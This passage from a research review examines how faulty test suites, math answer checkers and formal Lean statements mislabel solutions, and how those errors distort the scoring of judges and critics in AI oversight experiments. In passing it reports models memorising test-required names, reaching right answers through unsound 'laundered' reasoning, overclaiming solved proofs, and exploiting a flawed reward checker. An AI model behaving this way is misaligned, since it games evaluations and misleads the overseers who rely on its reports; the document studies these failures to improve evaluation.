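A tester can also start from a wrong program and look for an input that makes it fail. In Shi and colleagues' system, a model reads a program, guesses its weakness, runs small experiments and then writes an input to exploit that weakness. Adding these inputs to CodeContests+ raised the rejection rate to about 96% on both kinds of problem and left the acceptance rate almost unchanged. The system targeted programs already known to have been wrongly accepted, so the rejection rate may be lower for new programs. The best model tested, DeepSeek V3.2, found a failing input for only 65% of the wrong programs it targeted.

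For SWE-bench, Yu and colleagues combined coverage with a more realistic kind of mutation testing. A model first writes tests for code that the reference patch affects but the original tests don't cover. It then alters the reference patch to create plausible wrong patches that pass the original tests, and writes further tests to reject them. Three models vote on whether each altered patch is wrong or just solves the problem differently. If a test rejects a patch that they judge equivalent, a model loosens the test.

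The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

Some of those rejections may be undeserved if the new tests are unfair, and models made most of the decisions about fairness. The method can also miss mistakes that neither the models nor the researchers anticipate.

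### Formal specifications

A formal specification states in logic what the output must satisfy for every allowed input. A specification for finding the second largest number could require that the result r is in the list, that the list contains a larger number m, and that every number in the list either equals m or is no larger than r. Proof-checking software can confirm that a program meets these conditions for every list with at least two distinct numbers. The wrong program fails because it returns 4 for the list 4, 4, 1, which contains no number larger than 4.

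The guarantee covers only the conditions in the specification. If its author forgets the last condition, a program that returns the smallest number in the list also satisfies the specification.

Ma and colleagues had models write a formal specification for every task in SWE-bench Verified, then checked each specification. A version of the reference patch had to satisfy it, while the broken original and most mutants of the correct version had to violate it. Other models then tried to write wrong programs that satisfied the specification and correct programs that violated it.

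These checks cannot prove that a specification captures what an informal bug report means. The proof also applies to a translation of the Python code, not the code itself, and it relies on assumptions about functions that the patch calls but doesn't change. To check these points, the researchers ran code and had models look for mismatches. They could not build a suitable specification for 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with larger changes, mostly because the patch only renamed or moved code.

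Models still can't reliably write specifications on their own. Claude Opus 4.8 could nearly always write a program that provably met the specification it had written, but only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other models. Most of those that failed left out part of what the task required.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much the ordinary tests miss. Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, a model then tried to write a test that the patch failed and the reference patch passed. Patches for 58.2% of the tasks survived this audit. The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. The paper gives this share as 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 tasks. The tables report this run, but one passage in the appendix describes it as not yet done. In a related setting, where the model also wrote structured requirements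 in plain language, an audit overturned 122 of 421 passing patches.

On 242 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the same kind of audit cut the pass rate from 61.2% to 17.4%. These results are easier to compare when they all use the number of passing patches as the denominator:

| Study | Passing patches examined | Overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, Lite | 599, on 23 tasks with weak tests | 170 | 28% |
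| *UTBoost*, Verified | 584, on 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 | 16% |
| *SWE-ABS*, Verified | 11,041, from 30 agents | 2,184 | 20% |
| Ma and colleagues, Verified | 425, from one model | 134 | 32% |
| Ma and colleagues, Pro | About 148, from one model | About 106 | About 72% |

The shares depend on how thoroughly someone checked the patches. An auditor who studies one patch at a time will find errors that a general set of extra tests misses, so even the larger shares may be too low. They could also be too high, because a test that the reference patch passes may still check something the task doesn't require.

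### Tests that fail correct programs

The second-largest task does not define an answer for the list [4, 4], just as the median task does not define one for the empty list. A test that requires a particular result for [4, 4] can therefore fail a correct program.

In competition problems, unfair failures often come from test inputs that break the problem's rules. A correct program may crash on such an input or produce meaningless output. Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests and found that only 67.1% were valid. Professionals make this mistake too, and the 2007 world finals of a major university programming contest included an incorrect test.

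The other common cause is that a problem has several right outputs. A task may ask for an order in which to do a set of jobs when some must come before others. If there are no such restrictions, ten jobs can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, all of them right, and a suite that compares the output with one stored order would fail nearly every correct program. Such problems need a program that checks whether the order follows the rules. Invalid inputs and missing checking programs together explain why the original CodeContests tests failed at least 90% of the correct submissions on more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems that Wang and colleagues examined.

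Adding tests can cause more correct programs to fail. If each test has an independent 0.2% chance of failing a given correct program, a suite of 25 tests rejects about 5% of correct programs and a suite of 98 rejects about 18%. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that the larger versions of CodeContests+ rejected up to 89.35% of wrong programs but accepted fewer than 89.37% of correct ones. Shi and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of about 96% for correct programs, perhaps because they had first removed invalid inputs and repaired the checking programs. If the inputs are valid and the checking program is sound, a correct and sufficiently fast program passes any number of tests, so an acceptance rate that falls as tests are added is a sign of faulty tests.

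In software projects, unfair failures usually arise because developers wrote the tests to confirm their own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or task description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

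In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a tool use Python's type annotations when drawing diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working patch that used another name failed before any test could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features outside the description. One task described a single missing root in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three separate problems. Another 5.1% had other faults.

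The company chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to all 500. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the full share is at least that high because the company did not audit the other 362. The selection also explains why the audit found so few weak tests. Weak tests let wrong patches pass, so they are more common among tasks that models appear to solve.

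Unfair tests can also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

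Later in 2026, the company withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for every task and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review of each flagged task by five engineers labelled 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The company estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, not counting any faults that the filter missed.

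The "broken" tasks include some with overly strict tests, some with incomplete or misleading descriptions, and some with tests too weak to catch unfinished work. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

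A single badly designed test can both reject correct code and accept faulty code. *AuraForge* (2026) traced 179 wrong verdicts by security tests and found that three categories of fault all arose because someone had written the test with a single implementation in mind. Such a test can require details of that implementation and still miss other ways the code could fail.

In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both how often tests accept wrong patches and how often they reject correct ones. They asked AI agents to write tests for 619 software tasks, then ran those tests on 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches, as labelled by the official tests. The agent whose tests rejected the most wrong patches (88.6%) accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Its tests reproduced the original problem, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on just 9.2% of the tasks,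 and no other agent did better. A high rejection rate alone therefore does not show that a test suite works.

### An audit procedure

An experimenter can check a suite before using it to score judges. The steps below assume that a reference solution exists.

1. **Compare every test with the task.** For each expected result, find the sentence in the task that requires it, or the convention in the surrounding code that a competent programmer would follow. If there is none, add the requirement to the task or remove the test. Do this before collecting the answers to be judged, because changing the task afterwards changes what counts as right.

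2. **Run the reference solution many times.** Use a fresh copy of the environment for each run, with the same time limit and software versions as in the experiment. A test that fails at random in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs and a 95% chance in 60. Repair or remove any test with mixed results. Treat a crash of the testing system as a missing result and not as a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues repeat inconsistent runs and count a rejection only when the failure is stable.

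3. **Run several other correct solutions.** They should use different methods, and someone must have established that they are correct without relying on the suite. Otherwise the suite has already excluded the solutions that would reveal its unfair failures. If the task allows several outputs, include unusual ones. Shi and colleagues also feed their checking programs wrong outputs in the right format.

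4. **Run solutions that are known to be wrong.** Include the original broken code, mutants of the reference solution and mistakes that models have made on the same task. For each one that passes, find an input that exposes the error and add it to the suite. Keep some wrong solutions aside for a final measurement, because a suite will naturally do well on the programs used to improve it. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark whose tests experts curated, reports perfect acceptance and rejection rates on its collected solutions, but that does not guarantee the same result on new ones.

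5. **Have people review a random sample of labels.** Draw separate samples from the programs that passed and those that failed, since one contains the missed errors and the other the unfair failures. Reviewers should be able to run the code and should not know how the judges voted. If they find no mistakes in 60 randomly chosen passing programs, the true share of wrong programs among those that passed is probably below 5%. They can also examine cases where a critic or judge disputes the label, but should report these separately, because they are not a random sample.

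6. **Freeze the suite and rerun it on every answer.** If someone finds a faulty test after the judging has begun, correct it for all the answers and all the comparison groups. Correcting only the labels that a critic disputed would favour the judges who saw its critiques.

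## Checking mathematics by the final answer

A program that checks a mathematics solution by its final answer first extracts that answer from the text, usually by looking for an agreed marker such as a box. It then puts the answer into a standard form, for instance by deleting spaces and dollar signs. Finally, it tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer. It can compare the two as text, compare their numerical values, or use algebra software to check whether their difference simplifies to zero.

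### How each step can fail

Extraction fails when a solution doesn't end as the program expects. If a model leaves out the box and writes "so x = 12, and the area is 144", a program that falls back on the last number will extract 144 even if the problem was to find x. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the extraction method alone can change scores on a well-known set of competition problems by up to 10 points.

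Checkers reject many correct answers because of differences in format. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Each checker was tested only on the kinds of answer it claims to support.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
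| Text, then numerical, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

In a typical case, a checker accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on about half of the pairs, so experimenters who report only the library's name don't give enough detail for others to repeat the scoring. These percentages are not error rates for real solutions, because models don't produce all the variants equally often.

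Even a cleanly extracted answer may be hard to match. The answers 0.5 and 1/2 are equal, as are 3 hours and 180 minutes, but a comparison of text rejects both pairs. Comparing numerical values solves some of these cases but requires a tolerance for rounding. One of Xin's checkers accepted any number a that was close enough to the reference answer r:

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

This checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, but never when it was smaller. Being off by one is a common mistake in counting problems, so this tolerance would hide errors that judges should catch. Problems from AIME, an American competition, are unaffected because their answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

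Problems with several answers are harder to check. If the key for x² = 4 lists "2, −2", a solution may end with "x = ±2" or "−2 and 2". A strict comparison rejects both, while a program that extracts only the last number may pass a solution that gives just one root. With its default settings, Math-Verify rejected 37.5% of rewritten answer sets.

The key can also be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a benchmark problem about the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the problem gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, but the left side should be u + x√3. For the solution x = 0, y = 1, u is 1 and the problem's left side is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected model answers marked wrong to use as false labels. On inspection, 16.4% of these answers were right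 and had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

### Rule-based and model-based checkers

A checker that follows fixed rules rarely passes a wrong answer but often fails a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on a DeepSeek reasoning model's answers to problems from four collections. GPT-4o labeled the answers right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers passed were right, but on average they passed only 86% of the right answers.

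Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and a checker passes 86% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. It then labels about 48 answers wrong, of which about 8 are right. A judge who made no mistakes would accept those 8, and so would appear to accept about one in six wrong answers.

The checkers also missed more correct answers when the answering model was stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only strong models solve and whose answers are harder to match. An experimenter testing whether judges become less accurate as models improve could therefore mistake the checker's errors for the judges' errors.

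A language model can compare answers more flexibly. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers, across many subjects, that a Gemini model had judged right. A rule-based checker agreed on 22.2% of them, and a model trained for checking agreed on 78.7%. Some of Gemini's verdicts may be wrong, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with both kinds of checker and found that the choice matters less for competition problems with numerical answers.

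This flexibility makes checking less reliable. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on 500 competition problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some models have accepted a response containing only a colon.

Model-based checkers may also make the same errors as AI judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges' verdicts together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

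A common compromise is to apply the rules first and have a model check only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues found that this raised the share of right answers accepted by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of the accepted answers were still right. People can then review the answers on which the rules and the model disagree.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect comparison of final answers does not check the steps that led to them. Suppose the task is to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms. A model writes that the 6 in the numerator cancels the 6 in the denominator, leaving 1/4. The checker matches 1/4 to the answer key and marks the solution correct.

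But cancelling digits is not a valid method, since it also turns 13/39 into 1/9 when the correct answer is 1/3. A judge who rejects the solution for this reason has understood it, but scoring by the answer key counts the verdict as a false rejection. The same scoring gives full credit to a judge who accepts the solution because 1/4 looks familiar.

The experimenter can instead ask only whether the final answer is right. This works for 16/64 because the judge can do the division. On an olympiad problem, a judge who can't find the answer independently must rely mostly on the reasoning. If flawed reasoning often leads to right answers, a critic that points out real flaws will push judges towards rejecting right answers, which counts as a mistake.

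In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal call final-answer mathematics "a near miss" as a testbed because illogical steps in their pilot debates often led to the right answer, which was all the judge had to vote on. In their code experiments, by contrast, a critic could prove a program wrong by giving an input on which it failed.

To test whether the models might simply have remembered the answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems published in the preceding few months. The models still reached right answers through nonsensical steps, and the researchers conclude that the models, most obviously the Qwen ones, were "laundering reasoning". They give no counts, so it is unclear how common this was. New problems can also resemble old ones, and a model that works at length before writing its solution may have found a sound argument and summarised it badly.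 The effect on a debate experiment is the same either way, because the judge reads only the written steps.

### Studies that graded the reasoning

The problem predates today's reasoning models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a DeepMind model on grade-school word problems in several ways. For each version, they selected 200 problems it had answered correctly and had two people check every step of its solutions.

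A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate people's worked solutions. But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The best combination of methods reduced this share to 3.4%.

The raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure is an average across the two raters. Both found an error in only 7.9% of the solutions, while at least one found an error in 31.7%.

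In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how a small Qwen model trained on final answers reached correct ones through unsound reasoning. Four annotators sorted 131 such cases into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, and the paper's example is also 16/64. In 21 cases, which the researchers call miracle steps, the right expression suddenly appeared after a confused derivation that didn't support it.

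To see whether the model already knew these answers, the researchers made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where its solution had contained miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where its solution had other flaws. This suggests that the model recalled some answers and wrote steps to fit them, although the evidence is only correlational.

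The researchers then tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound means. Flawed solutions produced 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These shares are probably higher than they would be on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose problems that invite such solutions. But oversight experimenters also select difficult problems, and may sample many attempts to get a right answer. Mang and colleagues found that additional attempts by the answer-trained model produced more right answers based on flawed reasoning.

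Olympiad problems produced the widest gap. For Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, seven evaluators, all former national-level olympiad medallists or people with or working towards a relevant doctorate, graded solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the problems had a definite final answer:

| Model | Final answer right | Fully correct solution, among right answers |
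|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

Grading by final answer would have ranked DeepSeek R1 first and marked almost two thirds of its solutions right, although none of those was fully correct. The counts behind the percentages could be as small as one correct solution in eight for o1, so the differences in the last column mean little. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones.

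A judge also could not have relied on such models to admit failure. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which graded models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, notes that the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) examined 105 solutions to science questions, all of which had passed an automatic check of their steps. A GPT model without the answer key rejected the reasoning in 34 of them, and 25 of those had the right final answer. Some of the rejections may be mistaken, because no person checked the model's verdicts and it did not see all the intermediate information.

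The form of the question affects how easily a model can be right by luck. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) found right answers with wrong solutions in 5% of cases. It notes that a question beginning "Is it possible to…" allows a model to answer "No" for the wrong reason. It also found a few solutions that had the right idea but made a slip in the final calculation. An answer-only check rejects these solutions.

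### Labels for each step

One way to check the reasoning as well as the final answer is to have people label every step. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that contained incorrect information or that must be undone to reach the right solution. The researchers treated every step before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

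The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. These were solutions to grade-school problems, and harder problems need annotators who can follow them. Larger collections also contain errors. Recchia and colleagues describe PRM800K as containing 800,000 human labels on steps in competition mathematics, but according to Gupta and Joshi, its labels are wrong in about 20% of cases.

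Models can label steps more cheaply. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs a model to look for guesses, skipped steps, errors in logic or arithmetic, and misused theorems, and to name the earliest flaw even if the final answer is right. But model labels may be too unreliable to serve as an answer key. When pairs of open-weight models audited the 105 science solutions, they accepted most of them and agreed with each other hardly more often than they would by chance.

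Step labels also leave the experimenter to decide which flaws matter. A solution may find x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks only for |x|. Its reasoning contains an error but its answer is right, so the judge needs to know in advance whether to reject it. A proof can also fail even if every written step is correct, for example if it covers even numbers but omits odd ones.

### Rubrics with points for each claim

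A rubric lists what a good solution must establish and assigns points to each item. For simplifying 16/64, it could give one point for dividing the numerator and denominator by a common factor and one for the answer 1/4. The solution that cancels the sixes then earns one point out of two. A judge who objects to the cancellation is right about the first item, and the experimenter can score that verdict separately from the verdict on the answer.

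Elasky and colleagues suggest testing debate next on rubric-graded mathematics because each rubric item is a small claim that a critic can dispute and a judge can check.

Grading with rubrics requires writing a rubric for every problem and applying it to every solution. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rubrics and trained a small model to score each solution from 0 to 10. They estimate that this takes one Gemini call per problem, compared with about 200 if Gemini scored every step.

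The rubric-based model detected unsound solutions better than a small model that had only a general list of flaws, scoring 0.69 against 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions with full marks were flawed. Such scores can help train a model, but an answer key based on them would need human review.

A rubric can also be wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues warn that a correct solution may differ from the grader's reference solution, so a rubric written around one method can penalise another. Replacing the grader doesn't fix a bad rubric, and a weak grader adds its own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a study of science rubrics in which a weak AI judge gave credit for 19.8% of the items that a panel of stronger models considered unmet.

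### Machine-checked proofs in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the axioms and what the proof has already established. The kernel rejects a proof that skips a case or makes an unjustified division, however persuasive the proof is.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, division of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) drops the remainder. If nobody specifies that the numbers in the example are fractions, 16/64 and 1/5 both equal 0, and Lean accepts a proof that 16/64 = 1/5. Subtraction of natural numbers can cause similar errors, because 2 − 3 also equals 0.

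Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such traps in five benchmarks of formal statements. Their software produced 4,833 warnings in about 10,000 statements, counting different versions of the same benchmark separately. It could prove that 398 of these were real faults, and half of those came from the use of axioms in one benchmark. Finding other faults takes a reader who understands the mathematics. For example, one problem was to prove an inequality and find the cases in which both sides are equal, but the formal version left out the second part.

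Such faults can raise or lower a model's score. The researchers corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, and one model then proved 3 of them and another proved 2. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores instead. The AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was easier than the one he had meant. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

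Comparing each formal statement with the original takes expert time. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) limited manual comparison to statements with a high risk of mistranslation. Models can help choose which statements to review. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried GPT-5.2, it caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

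Experts may also disagree about what counts as the same statement. In a case from *Fyan* (2026), experts accepted a formal statement because the textbook it came from assumes finite dimension throughout. A stricter audit rejected it because the statement itself omitted that condition.

Proving that two formal statements imply each other doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Any two theorems imply each other, since each can be proved without the other. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore restricts the steps that a proof of equivalence may use. The researchers reviewed its test set of 511 pairs and relabelled 104 as not equivalent.

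The checking software can have faults too. A bug in older versions of Lean let at least three invalid proofs by a DeepSeek model appear successful. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, plans to make checking with independent software routine and is strengthening the kernel after a reported issue. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the usual criteria for accepting an important proof. The statement must match a trusted version, the files must compile cleanly, the proof must establish exactly that statement, and an independent kernel must accept it.

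Writing formal proofs used to take a lot of human labour. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes one measure of this, the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers proving small pieces of the prime number theorem in a few spare hours at weekends. AI systems now do much of this work, so checking the statements and running the software make up a larger share of what remains.

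Another limitation of formal proof in oversight experiments is that a separate proof can confirm an answer without checking the reasoning that judges read. For example, a solution might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, which is an invalid step that happens to give the right answer. A Lean proof that the two fractions are equal would confirm the answer but would not detect the error. To check the reasoning in solutions written in ordinary language, the experimenter would have to translate each one step by step, which can introduce errors, or ask judges to assess formal proofs instead.

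Formal proofs can be hard to judge. In November 2026, L. Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of primes, in 175,187 machine-written files. A critic, Nielsen, argued that the proof was empty because a geometric condition in it was defined so that it always held. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the files, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. The final statement was the standard one from Lean's mathematical library, and the proof relied only on the usual axioms.

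Schiller confirmed that the proof uses the trivial condition, but pointed out that a proof can contain trivial facts such as 2 = 2 and still be valid. Nielsen's observation was accurate, but it did not show that the proof was invalid. A judge who rejected the proof because of this objection would have had a bad reason, even if someone later found a real fault.

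## Scoring the judges, and how wrong labels distort the score

Once the checker has labelled every answer, the experimenter compares the judges' verdicts with the labels. Four outcomes are possible, because an answer can be right or wrong and a judge can accept or reject it. The usual scores combine the counts of these outcomes in different ways, and they can rank the same two judges in opposite orders.

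### From four counts to one score

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers the judge rejects.

When most answers are right, a careless judge can score higher on accuracy than a careful one. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a judge who accepts everything is 80% accurate. A careful judge who accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 16 of the wrong ones is 76% accurate.

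Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong answers equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − false acceptance rate) + (1 − false rejection rate)) / 2

The judge who accepts everything now scores 50%, the same as a coin toss, and the careful judge scores 77.5%. Some papers instead report Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, and it ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy.

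Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each label. For the label "right", the formula is

F1 = 2 × right accepted / (2 × right accepted + wrong accepted + right rejected)

The F1 score for "wrong" counts rejected wrong answers as successes. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.89 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so the average of the two, called macro-F1, is about 0.44. The careful judge gets 0.83 and 0.57, for a macro-F1 of 0.70. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of right answers varied between their settings and because one-sided advocacy made judges more willing to accept answers.

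But macro-F1 also depends on the share of right answers. If the careful judge keeps the same two error rates, the scores change as follows:

| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy, accepting everything | Accuracy, careful judge | Macro-F1, careful judge | Balanced accuracy, careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77.5% | 0.77 | 77.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | 0.70 | 77.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 75% | 0.55 | 77.5% |

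*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for this reason. In its example, two AI judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which contained one. The first judge found 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the second found 57% and cleared 92%. Accuracy and macro-F1 were higher for the second judge, but balanced accuracy was higher for the first. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting a judge by balanced accuracy identified the best one for ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for accuracy.

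Balanced accuracy can be noisy, however. With only 20 wrong answers, changing the verdict on one of them moves it by 2.5 percentage points. It also gives equal weight to the false acceptance and false rejection rates, which may not suit the experiment's purpose.

### False acceptances in reward training

When verdicts serve as rewards, the two mistakes have different effects. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified form of training in which the reward is wrong at random. In this setting, the direction of learning depends only on J. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and noise mostly slows the process. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

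Under this theory, the two error rates would be interchangeable, but in practice false acceptances do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report code-training experiments by Rad and colleagues in which J was 0.3. The model scored 20.8 when trained without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

The gap can become very large when a model can learn to cause the false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker also rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. False rejections don't reward wrong answers, but models do learn to avoid them. For example, one model began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

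Some false acceptances do less damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on 250 short Python problems, once with the original tests as the reward and once with about a hundred extra tests per problem. A wrong program that passes a weak test passes it every time, so these errors don't average out as random ones do. Still, after 400 training steps the two versions' scores on new problems differed by only 0.20 percentage points, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75. The errors were ordinary bugs in programs written by models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find more to exploit.

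An experiment whose judges might one day supply rewards should therefore report both error rates alongside any combined score. The successful debates in Elasky and colleagues' work, for example, mostly reduced false acceptances.

### When the assistant is right and when it is wrong

An assistant can raise judges' average accuracy and still often mislead them when it is wrong. Suppose unaided judges assess 70% of programs correctly, and an assistant that writes critiques assesses 80% correctly. With the critiques, the judges are right 90% of the time when the assistant is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 70% to 78%.

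On harder programs, the critic might be right only 60% of the time. If the judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy falls to 66%, which is worse than having no help. The critiques help only when the critic is right more than two thirds of the time. Readers can work out this threshold only if the experimenter reports results separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong. The experimenter should compare each result with unaided judges' accuracy on the same programs, because programs that confuse the critic may also be harder for people.

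The separation relies on the answer key, so when a critic finds a bug the tests miss, the case counts as one where the assistant was wrong.

### Label errors that have nothing to do with the verdict

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the checker and the judge tend to err on the same answers. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent given the truth. This means the judge rejects wrong answers at the same rate whether the checker catches or misses them, and accepts right answers at the same rate whether the checker passes or fails them.

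Let p be the share of answers that are truly right. Let a be the missed-error rate, the share of wrong answers that pass the checker, and b the unfair-failure rate, the share of right answers that fail it. A judge accepts a share h of the right answers and rejects a share s of the wrong ones, so the judge's true accuracy is

ph + (1 − p)s

For a right answer, the key is correct with probability 1 − b, and the judge then gets credit for accepting. With probability b the key is wrong, and the judge gets credit for rejecting. The expected credit for a right answer is therefore

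(1 − b)h + b(1 − h) = b + (1 − 2b)h

The same reasoning gives a + (1 − 2a)s for a wrong answer. The measured accuracy is

p[b + (1 − 2b)h] + (1 − p)[a + (1 − 2a)s]

If two groups judge the same answers, the terms that contain neither h nor s cancel when the experimenter subtracts one group's accuracy from the other's. The measured change is

p(1 − 2b) × (change in h) + (1 − p)(1 − 2a) × (change in s)

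Suppose half the programs are correct, and the tests pass every correct program and 20% of the incorrect ones. If assistance raises the share of incorrect programs that judges reject from 54% to 72% and changes nothing else, true accuracy rises by 9 points but measured accuracy rises by only 5.4. Detecting the smaller gain takes nearly three times more verdicts than detecting the larger one would.

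A real gain can appear as a loss if the help reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. In the same experiment, suppose critiques lead judges to reject 12 percentage points more of the wrong programs but also 8 points more of the right ones. Their true accuracy rises by 2 points. The label errors shrink the measured improvement on wrong programs but not the measured loss on right ones, so measured accuracy falls by 0.4 points.

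### Label errors that the judge shares

It is often implausible that a judge's errors are independent of errors in the labels. The test writer and the unaided judge may both overlook the same unusual input. A critic that reads the code closely may find exactly the bugs that the tests miss.

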